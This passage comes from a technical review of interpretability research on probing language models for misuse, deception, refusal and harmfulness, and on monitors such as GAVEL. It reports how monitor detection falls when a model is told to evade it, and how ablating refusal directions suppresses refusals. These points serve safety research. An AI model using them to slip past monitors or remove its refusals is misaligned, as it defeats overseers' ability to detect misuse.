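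Conjunctions of more elements are easier to trigger by mistake. With k elements and a threshold of k − 0.5, a case that lacks one element still triggers the rule if each of the others exceeds 1 + 0.5/(k − 1), which is 1.5 for two elements, 1.25 for three and 1.125 for five.

Linear rules fail altogether for some concepts that cover two different conjunctions. Suppose a scam is either a threat about taxes or a show of affection followed by a request for gift cards:

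| Case | Threat (A) | Tax (B) | Affection (C) | Gift cards (D) | Scam? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Romance scam | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Lovers' quarrel in a novel | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Question about tax on gift cards | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |

A linear rule that catches both scams needs w_A + w_B > t and w_C + w_D > t, so its four weights must add up to more than 2t. To avoid flagging the other two cases, it needs w_A + w_C ≤ t and w_B + w_D ≤ t, so the same four weights must add up to at most 2t. These requirements contradict each other, so no linear rule works. XOR, which is true when exactly one of two elements is present, has no linear rule either, as in the earlier example of striped animals at opposite corners of a square.

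A probe that can use the products ab and cd classifies all four cases correctly with the rule ab + cd > 0.5. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) treat linear probes as the lowest level of a hierarchy. The second level also allows products of two coordinates, the third allows products of three, and so on. They prove that a family of probes must be one of these levels if its members are weighted sums of the same finite set of functions, with adjustable weights, and the family doesn't depend on the choice of axes or origin. On an artificial XOR task in 64 dimensions, a linear probe had an accuracy of 0.501 and a quadratic (second-level) probe had an accuracy of 1.000.

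They also tested a grammatical combination, subject-verb agreement in number, on three small Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters. They trained linear probes for simple features of each word, then combined the probes' scores. A weighted sum reached an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.76, and a product of two weighted sums reached 0.90 to 0.96. Probes trained to detect the interaction in the raw activations scored 20 to 32 points lower than the product. At least in these models, probing for the elements first and then combining the scores worked better.

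Their safety example is a "policy mismatch", in which a model either complies with a risky request or refuses a harmless one. This is the XOR of risk and refusal. A weighted sum of a risk score and a refusal score reached 0.906, and a product of the two reached 0.976. The 0.906 is surprisingly high, because if the scores were clean 0s and 1s and all four combinations were equally common, any weighted sum would get 0.5. Some combinations were probably much rarer than others. A linear probe can score well on a concept it can't represent if the test data contain few of the cases it gets wrong.

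### Whether networks compute combinations

If a network represented two balanced, unrelated features but not their combination, a linear probe could still reach about 75% accuracy on their XOR (whether exactly one is present), by treating it as "A or B" and getting one of the four combinations wrong. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Marks (2024) took statements about cities, half of them containing the word "not", and put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each. A model has no obvious use for knowing whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" appears, and Marks expected probes to reach only about 75%, but linear probes on layer 14 of Llama-2-13B were nearly perfect. After Marks shuffled the model's weights, probes could still read the two words but no longer beat 75% on their XOR, so the combination depended on something the model had learned.

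This was worrying for anyone who relies on probes. Suppose we train a probe for A on data in which B is always absent. A and "exactly one of A and B" then agree on every training example, so the probe will use both. When B is present, the two have opposite values, so their contributions cancel and the probe can't tell whether A is present. B could be any feature that didn't vary in training. For example, if every training statement was about geography, a truth probe might fail on statements about other topics.

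Linear probes often generalise, though, and replies to Marks suggested that they do so because simple features are stronger than their XORs. Suppose A moves activations by s along one axis and the XOR of A and B moves them by 1 along another. In training, B is absent, so the difference-of-means direction is (s, 1), and cases with A score s² + 1 while the others score 0. When B is present, cases with A score s² and the others score 1. With s = 2, the gap shrinks from 5 to 3, but the probe still classifies every case correctly, as it does for any s above 1. In Marks's data, activations varied far more with the single words than with their XOR, which became visible only from about the sixth direction of greatest variation. A truth probe trained on Alice's statements worked on Bob's, but probes transferred less well from plain statements to negated ones.

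Why would a model represent something so useless? One commenter proposed that it is a by-product of shared machinery. If the attention heads that write feature A also help to write B, they may write A slightly differently when B is present. The activation is then

x = a·v + b·u + ab·δ

where v and u are the directions for A and B, and δ is the small systematic difference. If δ doesn't lie in the plane of v and u, a linear probe can read ab from it, and a + b − 2ab is the XOR. On this account, a readable conjunction needn't be a feature that the model computed for any purpose.

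Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, had shown by construction that a single layer can compute "A and B" for every pair of many features at once. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a small network on this task to see what it would learn. With 100 inputs, three of them active at a time, there are 4,950 pairs, but the network had only 1,000 neurons. Each neuron ended up giving every input one of two weights, roughly 0.1 or −0.25, apparently at random. For any pair of inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups. A neuron outputs the weighted sum plus a constant (0.05 here), or zero if that is negative:

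| Active inputs | Weights 0.1, 0.1 | Weights 0.1, −0.25 | Weights −0.25, 0.1 | Weights −0.25, −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the outer columns, subtracting the inner ones and multiplying by four gives 1 when both inputs are active and 0 otherwise. The other inputs add noise, which averages out over the many neurons in each group. Other weighted sums of the same columns give XOR or any other function of the two inputs. But in Newgas's example the weights for XOR are about 2.4 times as large overall as those for reading a single input, so a penalty on large weights will push a probe towards the single input. The noise also grows quickly with the number of elements in the combination, so a concept like deception, which needs at least three, will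 probably be harder to detect.

Newgas found a similar readout when the neurons' weights stayed at their random starting values, but Marks's shuffled Llama model gave no readable XOR, so random weights are not always enough. Not all trained models show the effect either. One person who replied to Marks tried a similar experiment with product reviews on another model, and the XOR probe reached at most 75% accuracy. Another found that probe accuracy on Pythia-70m exceeded 75% only in the last layer at one point in training.

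The evidence therefore suggests a mixture of the two possibilities, in which models represent the elements strongly and some models also represent their combinations weakly. The directions for threats and payments are already enough to separate scams from ordinary chat, so training a probe on that task does not push it to use the weaker representation of the combination. For that, the training data would need to include harmless examples that contain one element without the other.

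### GAVEL

A monitor can also combine the elements itself, outside the network. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that detects 23 "cognitive elements" in a model's activations and applies logical rules to them. Some elements are topics, such as taxation or payment tools. Others are things the model does, such as making a threat, building trust, posing as a human or telling the user to click on something.

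For each element, the researchers had GPT-4.1 write about 300 short texts, such as threatening sentences. When the monitored model just read these texts, its activations matched the element poorly. So they asked it to revise each text while "thinking about" the element, such as making threats, and recorded its activations as it wrote. For every token, they kept the attention outputs from a run of middle and later layers (13 to 26 in Mistral-7B). Detection using attention outputs caught 95.5% of violations on average, compared with 82.3% using MLP outputs.

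The detector is a small recurrent network that reads five tokens at a time and gives a separate probability for each element. Each training example was labelled with a single element, but the detector found several elements on the same token in 54% of the malicious dialogues it detected. Because the detector isn't linear, its success doesn't show that each element lies along one direction.

An element counts as present if it has appeared anywhere in a window of recent tokens, which in most of the experiments was the whole conversation. The rules then combine elements with "and", "or" and "not":

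| Misuse | Rule |
|---|---|
| Tax scam | Threat AND taxation |
| SQL injection (an attack on a database) | Writing a database query AND incorrect query syntax |
| Phishing | Creating content AND (telling someone to click OR telling someone to provide something OR personal information) |
| Election propaganda | Creating content AND electoral politics |
| E-commerce scam | Personal information AND payment tools AND any of seven instructions to the user |

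Together, these rules have the form "(A and B) or (C and D)", which no weighted sum of elements can express. For a graded score, Rozenfeld and colleagues take the geometric mean of the elements' probabilities, so that one very strong element doesn't cause a false alarm. For example, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0.1.

They tested nine kinds of misuse. For each kind, they used 150 violating conversations, setting aside 50 to choose thresholds, and wrote 500 harmless conversations on closely related subjects. For racist content, for example, the harmless conversations included questions about an ethnic group's history. The table gives averages for Mistral-7B. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on violations and the accuracy on harmless conversations.

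| Method | AUROC | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| Classifier trained on whole misuse categories | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| Llama Guard 4 (reads the text) | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool (reads the text) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| CAST (direction for malicious content) | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

CAST is the closest of these to a linear probe. It measures how far activations lie along a direction derived from pairs of malicious and neutral examples. Its AUROC was 0.99 for racist and anti-LGBTQ content but 0.08 for tax scams, so it usually scored tax scams lower than harmless conversations about similar things. Maliciousness therefore looks like a diffuse concept, but the result may also reflect how CAST was used, since it had been adapted from a method for steering models and applied to whole conversations joined into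 one text.

The most informative comparison is with the classifier for whole categories, which also used attention outputs. It did nearly as well as GAVEL on most categories, and about three quarters of its false positives came from two of them, phishing (35%) and elections (12%). Splitting misuse into elements therefore helped most where harmless text on the same subject was easily mistaken for misuse.

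The result was reversed on ordinary conversations. GAVEL flagged 8.8% of one set of chats and 0.8% of another, while the category classifier flagged 3% of the first set and none of the second. At the 8.8% rate, if one conversation in a thousand were a scam and GAVEL caught every one, there would be about 88 false alarms for each scam.

When attackers surrounded the harmful content with irrelevant chatter, GAVEL caught at least 86% of violations, while GPT-4, judging the text of the conversation, caught 0 to 55%, depending on the category. But when attackers told the model to avoid detection, GAVEL's rate for tax scams fell to 71%, while GPT-4 caught 91%. With element detectors trained on English texts, GAVEL also caught 86 to 98% of violations in Spanish and Mandarin across four categories.

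The accuracy of the rules depends on how well people write them. As written, the election rule covers a school essay on voting systems as well as propaganda. Elements can also occur together in harmless conversations. A genuine support agent who asks a customer for an address and card details to process a refund satisfies the e-commerce rule, and false positive rates for that rule ranged from 0 to 14% across experiments. Using a window that spans the whole conversation makes false positives more likely, because a threat in a short story and a later question about a tax return would together count as a "tax scam".

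Rozenfeld and colleagues argue that explicit rules are a strength because an auditor can see which elements set off an alarm and dispute the rule. They also offer a tool that writes elements and rules automatically. With its rules, GAVEL caught between 76 and 98% of cases in samples from existing safety datasets, but these figures are hard to interpret without a false positive rate. GPT-4.1 generated both the main test conversations and the training texts. All four monitored models had only 4 to 8 billion parameters.

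### Deception as a description of intentions

Another GAVEL experiment concerns deception directly. A model gives medical advice while covertly promoting a particular service, and the rule for detecting this is healthcare AND (being deceptive OR promoting) AND (building trust OR role playing). The rule caught 73% of cases, compared with 24% for GPT-4. But "being deceptive" is itself one of the elements, so the rule narrows down what kind of deception to look for, and the classifier still has to detect the deception.

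*A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* argues that this kind of difficulty may be unavoidable. When we call a system deceptive, we describe it as we describe people, in terms of beliefs and aims. Interpretability research describes algorithms in terms of directions, features, and the circuits that connect them. Both descriptions can be true of the same system even if no part of one matches a part of the other. Under the paper's definition, a model trained to say that the sky is green whatever the circumstances isn't strategically deceptive, because what it says doesn't depend on what it believes about its listeners. The definition also excludes much sycophancy, which other researchers count as lying.

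The essay describes several ways in which the two levels might be related. It would be convenient if one internal variable matched the intention, as a "refusal direction" seems to match a model's decision to refuse. Deception might instead be built from simpler mental states that do match internal variables, as in the conjunctive account. A network might also have several overlapping mechanisms and use different ones depending on how a question is phrased.

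In the hardest case, a concept lies in how the parts of a network work together, and no individual part represents it. A chess program that searches through possible moves can determine that one move is better than another, but this comes from the search as a whole and not from a stored fact. The essay uses an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, in which a visitor to Oxford sees the colleges, libraries and offices and then asks where the university is. The university is the way those parts are organised, so it is a mistake to look for it among them. If deception is like this, a search for the deception feature will fail however good the tools are.

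The essay proposes breaking strategic deception into abilities that researchers could study one at a time: modelling the world, including what others believe; modelling oneself; modelling the user; pursuing long-term goals; and hiding one's reasoning. This list is longer than the definition of deception as asserting something one believes to be false with the aim of misleading, and each ability may need to be broken down further.

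A commenter objected that a detector could be useful even if nobody can find deception itself, because it might compare a model's beliefs with its outputs. The commenter argued that if a model represents a fact in a simple way and outputs the opposite, it is lying, and that a monitor that caught every lie would also catch strategic deception.

One of the essay's writers doubted both steps. Models may store "Paris is the capital of France" in a form we can look up, but that doesn't mean they store "this safeguard is adequate" or "this program has no security flaws" in the same way. A model can also mislead without lying, by saying what the listener wants to hear, whether or not it is true. The commenter thought a model might keep track of the truth even then, but whether it does is an empirical question.

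The same writer conceded that a probe trained on labelled examples of a particular bad behaviour may not need these problems to be solved. It only has to find something in the activations that reliably accompanies the behaviour, and even high-level properties such as intentions can leave traces there. This is a large concession, since most of the lie detectors in use are probes of this kind. But people usually label the examples by behaviour or instructions, because they can't observe a model's beliefs and aims directly. If lies in two settings have only their intentions in common, there is no particular reason to expect a probe trained on one setting to work in the other.

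## How models represent harmfulness and refusal

Refusal is the safety concept with the best-known evidence for a single direction. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues computed a direction in chat models by subtracting the mean activation on harmless requests from the mean on harmful ones. Steering along this direction made the models refuse harmless requests, and ablating it made them refuse far fewer harmful ones. They concluded that a single direction mediates refusal, meaning that the decision to refuse depends on it.

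Harmfulness is a property of a request, whereas refusal is something the model does. A well-trained chat model nearly always refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, so a direction computed from the two kinds of request could represent either harmfulness or refusal. Later work has looked for more refusal directions, and for a direction that tracks harmfulness even when the model doesn't refuse.

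### Refusal cones

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of by comparing prompts. A direction qualified if adding more of it made refusal steadily more likely, and if ablating it reduced refusals of harmful requests without changing the answers to harmless ones. The search turned up whole cones of such directions. A cone contains every combination

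r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero

of N perpendicular directions b. The weights can't be negative because subtracting one of the b's would work against refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues tested each cone by sampling 256 directions from it, and found cones of up to five dimensions in all their models, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families and had between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. As they added dimensions, more of the sampled directions had weak effects, especially in the smaller models.

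A cone doesn't by itself make refusal a diffuse concept. Cosine, the usual measure of how alike two directions are, is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Any two edges of the cone have a cosine of 0, but the direction through the middle of a five-dimensional cone has a cosine of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with each edge, and a higher one with every other direction in the cone. A probe along the middle would therefore respond to a shift along any direction in the cone. The cone also describes which shifts can make a model refuse, not whether different kinds of harmful request move the activations along different directions inside it.

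Nor do perpendicular directions always belong to separate mechanisms. If v has length 1 and is perpendicular to r, ablating v leaves the reading along r unchanged at that layer:

r·(x − (v·x)v) = r·x

Later layers, however, take the altered activation as input and may write less along r. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this when they optimised a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-of-means direction. Ablating either one weakened the other in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter test, representational independence, which requires that ablating either direction leave the cosine between the activations and the other direction unchanged at every layer considered. By penalising violations of this condition during training, they found several directions that affected refusal but barely influenced one another, though each new one had a smaller effect than the last.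 In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several of these directions had a cumulative effect, but ablating several difference-of-means directions from different layers did not.

This is good evidence that refusal in these models has more than one mechanism. It is less clear how much the extra mechanisms matter in ordinary use, because optimisation can find routes to the output that ordinary prompts seldom take. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that changing a prompt's text can alter how strongly the activations express the first of their independent directions, so at least that one can be influenced through the input. They optimised all the directions towards the same target responses, which may have kept the search from finding more distinct mechanisms.

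Their measurements also suggest that the original difference-of-means direction represents more than refusal. Gemma 2 2B normally scores 55.8 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Ablating this direction lowered the score to 47.8, while ablating an optimised direction lowered it to 51.4.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Chat models also decline requests that have nothing to do with safety, such as a request to transcribe a recording they can't hear. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal in the chat versions of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. Seven of the categories concern safety or content policy, including hate speech, help with crimes, professional advice the model isn't qualified to give, and prompts designed to test over-refusal (refusing harmless requests). The other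 four are requests that treat the model as a person, incomplete requests, questions with no determinate answer, and tasks the model can't perform.

Joad and colleagues computed a difference-of-means direction for each category from 32 prompts that the model should decline and 32 harmless ones, using the activations just before the reply begins. The cosines between categories were typically 0.4 to 0.6. In Gemma, they average 0.71 among the seven safety categories, 0.64 among the other four, and 0.42 between the two groups. The directions for hate speech and crime are nearly the same (0.92), while those for incomplete requests and over-refusal are almost perpendicular (−0.06). Sampling noise can't explain these differences between categories, since directions computed from different samples of the same category had average cosines above 0.95. Most of the categories share one pool of harmless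 prompts, which if anything makes their directions look more alike.

Joad and colleagues found that steering along any of the 11 directions made the models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless, even though the directions differ so much. The table shows the percentage of requests that Gemma refused at two steering strengths.

| Category that supplied the direction | Harmful, strength 30 | Harmless, strength 30 | Harmful, strength 100 | Harmless, strength 100 |
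|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treating the model as a person | 95 | 38 | 100 | 97 |
| Incomplete requests | 92 | 38 | 98 | 88 |
| Over-refusal test | 95 | 65 | 100 | 98 |
| Help with crimes | 98 | 66 | 100 | 100 |
| Unqualified advice | 98 | 82 | 100 | 100 |

Joad and colleagues conclude that all the directions act as one control knob for refusal. Their main evidence comes from the higher steering strength, where the model refuses nearly everything, so any two directions would look alike. At a lower strength of 30, the directions differ more in Gemma. Those for over-refusal and for treating the model as a person both led it to refuse 95% of harmful requests, but the first led it to refuse 65% of harmless requests and the second 38%. Llama's results fit the claim better. With mild steering, it refused between 46 and 60% of harmful requests and between 30 and 34% of harmless ones across all the directions.

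A shared component would explain much of the similarity. Suppose each category's direction, scaled to length 1, combines a common direction c with a private one pᵢ:

rᵢ = a·c + b·pᵢ, where a² + b² = 1

If the private directions are perpendicular to c and to one another, any two categories have a cosine of a². A cosine of 0.5 then means that a is about 0.71, so a push of length 100 along any category's direction includes a push of 71 along c. Quite different directions can therefore share a large component. A shared component can't explain why the directions for incomplete requests and over-refusal both make Gemma refuse, because those two have almost nothing in common. They look more like two edges of a refusal cone.

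Counting refusals also misses differences in the reasons the model gives. Joad and colleagues steered models along different directions and used a language model to sort the replies by the reason given. When they steered Gemma along the direction for treating the model as a person, it cited its own limits in all its refusals of harmful requests, for instance that it is a text-based AI with no body. Along the direction for incomplete requests, it claimed not to understand in 76% of its refusals, and along the direction for inappropriate topics, it cited safety or ethics in all of them. The pattern was weaker in the other models. Most of Qwen's directions, including the one for treating the model as a person, led to refusals on safety grounds.

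These categories might differ by topic instead of by type of refusal. Joad and colleagues tested this by rewriting each category's prompts to keep the topic but invite a different type of refusal, then recomputing the direction. Turning safety prompts into requests beyond the model's abilities raised the number of refusals that cited inability from 6 to 26 out of 50. Of the six rewritings, two had no such effect and three had only a small one. The type of refusal therefore seems to account for part of the geometry, but the experiment doesn't rule out a role for topic.

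When Joad and colleagues ablated a direction derived from safety refusals, Gemma stopped refusing almost all the requests in the safety categories, but still refused 34 to 45% of those in the other four. Llama and Qwen mostly kept 30 to 50% of their refusals in those four categories, though they kept fewer for incomplete requests. Llama also kept 43% in one of the safety categories, but the test prompts were ones that Gemma had refused, so part of the difference between the models may come from the choice of prompts. In Gemma, ablating the direction from any one of the 11 categories had a much weaker effect, changing no more than about 14% of refusals in a pooled test. Adding any one of these directions is enough to cause refusal, but removing one seldom prevents it, as one would expect if several parts of the activation can each trigger a refusal.

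Joad and colleagues used SAEs to look for the shared part, ranking features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. Steering with the average direction of a category's top ten features raised both refusal and over-refusal, as before, while random features had much weaker effects. They describe a core of features shared by all 11 categories and a tail of features specific to one or a few, such as those active on requests for harassing messages, dated stock tips or audio transcription.

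The size of the core is uncertain. Joad and colleagues report that the top 1,000 features of every category had 893 in common at layer 20, but this can't be right, because two of the categories share only 767. Even 767 is far more than the 61 or so that two random lists of that length would share, given a dictionary of 16,384 features. But because so few features are active on any one token, the lower part of each list may have little to do with refusal. The core features also don't have a constant meaning. A language model labelled one of them "Malware and doxxing requests" when given prompts about crime, but described it as a request to translate or transcribe attached media when given prompts about unsupported tasks.

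### Fifty-five kinds of harm

Most of these refusal directions come from broad categories. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) divided harm into 55 narrower subtypes, such as employment scams, racial hate and weapons. They trained a linear probe for each subtype on the attention outputs of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The probes had a mean accuracy of 0.90 on held-out data. Shah and colleagues then asked how many dimensions the 55 probe directions occupy.

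Their measure is effective rank. One places the 55 weight vectors side by side in a matrix and computes its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, where σ₁² is the largest total squared length that the vectors can have along any single direction, σ₂² is the largest along any direction perpendicular to that one, and so on. The sum of all the σₖ² is called the energy. The effective rank at a level τ is the smallest number of components that together hold at least a share τ of the energy:

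K = min { m : (σ₁² + … + σ_m²) / (σ₁² + … + σₙ²) ≥ τ }

At τ = 0.95, the effective rank was 1 in every layer except the second-to-last, meaning that a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the energy of 55 probes in each of those layers. Shah and colleagues called the harmfulness subspace low-rank and linear. Results for Qwen2-7B were similar, but only at lower values of τ.

This sounds like a compact concept, but an effective rank of 1 still leaves room for every subtype to have a direction of its own. Suppose each probe direction is the sum of a common part of length 5 and a private part of length 1, all perpendicular to one another:

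wₖ = 5c + pₖ

Each vector has a squared length of 25 + 1 = 26, so the total energy is 55 × 26 = 1,430. The first component accounts for 55 × 25 + 1 = 1,376 of this, or 96%. The effective rank at 95% is therefore 1, although there are 55 private directions. Subtracting the average of the 55 vectors first leaves only the differences between subtypes, and the effective rank at 95% rises to 52. The measure Shah and colleagues used mostly reflects the size of the common part.

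A large common part would still help a monitor if it represents harm, because a probe trained on 54 of the subtypes would then detect the 55th through the part they share. But Shah and colleagues used only ten prompts per subtype, and they trained all 55 probes against the same ten safe prompts from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. Any difference between the harmful questions and those ten instructions, such as length, format or vocabulary, could affect every probe and become part of the common direction.

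The weapons probe at layer 16 and the data theft probe at layer 19 shared nine of the ten words they responded to most strongly, including "Halifax", "Fairfield", "spokesman" and "the". Neither probe seems to have isolated its subject, and what they share doesn't look much like harm. When Shah and colleagues combined all the probes and tested them on different sets of harmful and harmless prompts, the mean accuracy fell to 0.65. A better test of what the subtypes share would compare each subtype's harmful prompts with harmless ones on the same subject, for example prompts about weapons with prompts about museum exhibits of weapons.

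Shah and colleagues also ablated each probe's direction and trained a new probe on what remained. The new probes were again highly accurate, which they took as a sign that each subtype has a more complicated representation than one direction. The two-axis example from earlier in this reference gives a simpler explanation. There, harm moves every prompt along the vector (3, 0), so it has exactly one direction, but logistic regression tilts the probe to (1, −1). Ablating the probe's direction leaves half the shift, (1.5, 1.5), and a new probe can pick that up:

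| | Scores on the original probe (x₁ − x₂) | Scores on a new probe after ablation (x₁ + x₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 4, 8 |
| Harmful prompts | 3, 3, 3 | 3, 7, 11 |

The new probe's AUROC is 0.67, and it could easily be much higher, because there are thousands of axes and many of them partly reflect the same difference. A second probe's success can therefore mean that the concept has several directions, or only that the first probe found the wrong one. Ablating the difference between the two groups' means would be more informative, because no weighted sum could then give the harmful and harmless training prompts different average scores, so none could separate them cleanly.

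Interventions provided little evidence that the model uses the 55 directions. Llama responded safely to 89 of 100 harmful prompts without ablation, and to 91 with either all 55 directions or only the dominant one ablated. A difference of two prompts is too small to interpret. Steering against the dominant direction did make responses safer, but this doesn't show how the model normally uses that direction.

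Another experiment shows how much of this geometry can come from wording. In *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, an exploratory forum report, Maruyama and Pace followed seven categories of harm through 39 training stages of Olmo 3 7B, whose developers released its intermediate versions. Like Shah and colleagues, they used Alpaca prompts as the harmless examples. At the first stage, before the network had learned anything, the directions already had AUROCs of about 0.9 or more. When a language model rewrote the test prompts with different vocabulary, the AUROCs at early stages dropped to roughly 0.6 to 0.8. These rose during training and were high in the final models, so the trained network represents something beyond the words in the training prompts.

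The seven directions in Olmo never merged. Violence, drugs, financial crime and non-violent crime stayed close together, privacy violations lay furthest from the rest, and hate speech and discrimination were in between. This arrangement was also already visible at the first stage. The prompts about violence and crime probably share words that the prompts about privacy lack, and a network with random weights preserves such similarities. Cosines between harm directions can therefore reflect the vocabulary of a dataset as much as the model's concepts.

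### Harmfulness without refusal

To separate harmfulness from refusal, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used harmful instructions that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. They compared the activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the fixed markers that the chat format adds after the instruction. They chose these positions because models refused far fewer harmful instructions when the markers were missing, which suggested that refusal forms at the markers.

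At each position, Zhao and colleagues located the cluster of refused harmful instructions and the cluster of accepted harmless ones, and then checked which of the two the unusual cases fell closer to:

| Instruction | Nearer cluster at the end of the instruction | Nearer cluster at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Harmful | Accepted |
| Harmless but refused | Harmless | Refused |

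The activations thus seem to reflect harmfulness first and the decision to refuse a few tokens later. Zhao and colleagues point out that the later clusters could still represent harmfulness if the model's judgment of it changes and becomes incorrect.

Zhao and colleagues therefore tested the two directions by steering. Each direction made models refuse harmless instructions, so refusals alone couldn't distinguish them. They then appended a question to each instruction, asking the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the instruction could cause harm. For a harmless instruction, the model normally answers "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

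The first result is stronger. A direction that only encouraged refusal would not be expected to produce "Certainly", so the harmfulness direction must affect something closer to the model's judgment of the request. The second result is ambiguous. In an exchange below the paper's online summary, a reader noted that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer, and Zhao and colleagues agreed that the refusal direction may work at a shallow level, by making words of refusal more likely. If it makes "No" more likely, the answer would stay "No" whether or not the model's judgment had changed.

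It is also somewhat unclear what the harmfulness direction measures. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that in 71 of 75 pretraining runs, readings along such a direction depended mainly on which token ended the instruction. Zhao and colleagues also took their readings at that token, so an experiment would have to match the endings of harmful and harmless instructions to rule out this effect.

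Nevertheless, the separation can help detect jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. For some kinds of jailbreak, the activations at the end of the instruction still lay near the harmful cluster even though the model complied. A detector based on these clusters recognised 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks in the open model Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to screen text. A monitor that read only the refusal direction would probably miss such prompts, because the model did not refuse them.

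Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions vary across risk categories, while refusal directions are more uniform. The uniformity of refusal agrees with the high cosines that Joad and colleagues measured among safety refusals just before the reply. The variation in harmfulness is harder to reconcile with the effective rank of 1 that Shah and colleagues reported, though the shared safe prompts may have made their 55 directions look more alike than they are. If Zhao and colleagues' finding holds, harmfulness is the more diffuse concept, and the model converts it into a more compact decision to refuse.

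### Centroids, neighbours and fitted boundaries

The shape of harmfulness also affects which kind of detector works best. Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, compared three ways of reading it in nine chat models with 1.2 to 70 billion parameters, a wider range than most studies of harm directions cover. The centroid readout compares an activation h with the mean safe and unsafe prompts:

m(h) = ‖h − μ_unsafe‖ − ‖h − μ_safe‖

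The first readout is positive when h lies closer to the safe mean. The neighbourhood readout compares h's average distances to the eight nearest safe and the eight nearest unsafe training prompts. The third readout is a linear probe fitted by logistic regression. Sim and Park computed all three at every layer, summarised the resulting series of scores, and passed the summary to a small final classifier.

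They used seven benchmarks of safe and unsafe prompts. The table compares two tests. The first used new prompts from the same benchmarks they had trained on. In the second, harder test, they trained on six benchmarks and tested on the seventh, which was one of three they had designated as hard in advance.

| Readout | AUROC, same benchmarks | AUROC, unseen hard benchmark | Unsafe prompts caught at 5% false positives, unseen hard benchmark |
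|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid | 0.883 | 0.837 | 37.5% |
| Neighbourhood | 0.942 | 0.789 | 20.2% |
| Fitted linear probe | 0.950 | 0.825 | 33.8% |

The fitted probe was the best on familiar benchmarks, and the centroid readout was the best on unfamiliar ones. Because the centroid readout has the same boundary as a difference-of-means probe, this comparison is mostly between two ways of choosing a direction, rather than between regions and directions. Sim and Park measured the gap between the average safe and unsafe scores, relative to the spread within each group. On the unseen hard benchmarks, the centroid readout kept 95% of the gap it had in training and a difference-of-means direction kept 92%, while the fitted probe kept only 31%. These results show that tilting a probe to suit its training data can make it worse at separating safe from unsafe inputs on unfamiliar data.

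Only the neighbourhood readout makes real use of separate regions, and its score fell the most on unseen benchmarks. This would be expected if harmful prompts form local groups that differ between benchmarks, since a new group has few labelled neighbours. All three readouts stayed well above 0.5, so some of the difference between safe and unsafe prompts carries over. Means don't always do better, however. When Sim and Park combined scores from all layers, difference-of-means directions did better than fitted probes on ToxicChat, a set of real user conversations (0.877 against 0.799), but worse on DoNotAnswer, a set of questions that models shouldn't answer (0.868 against 0.933).

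Sim and Park also included a probe based on the refusal direction. Its average AUROC on familiar benchmarks was 0.907, compared with 0.941 for a probe fitted to harmfulness at the best single layer. The gap is more likely to come from how Sim and Park chose the direction than from what it represents, because difference-of-means directions for harmfulness scored only 0.911, even with all layers combined. The gap therefore adds little to the evidence that refusal and harmfulness are different.

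*Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction* (Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues, 2026) makes the clearest recent case for a single direction. The researchers look for the layer where safe and unsafe concepts are easiest to separate and train a linear classifier there, without changing the model's weights. They report that one direction at that layer separates safe from unsafe content across areas including law, finance, cybersecurity and education, tasks including detecting toxicity and prompt injection (hidden instructions in a model's input), and 16 languages besides English. They also find this method more robust than having a model evaluate the text.

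This breadth makes it unlikely that the classifier depends on the vocabulary of one dataset. Harmfulness may be compact, but training could also have combined several unrelated directions into the one the classifier uses. Sim and Park's tests on unseen benchmarks are more direct evidence about compactness, and the losses there suggest that one direction covers much of what people call unsafe, though not all of it equally well.

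### Scanning a model's safety geometry

If safety training shapes these representations, their geometry might show whether someone has altered a model. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) presents AMS, a scanner from Google that measures how far apart harmful and harmless content lie in activation space, in standard deviations (σ). It also compares the model's safety direction with the original model's. The researchers tested AMS on 14 versions of open models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, some with intact safety training and some without.

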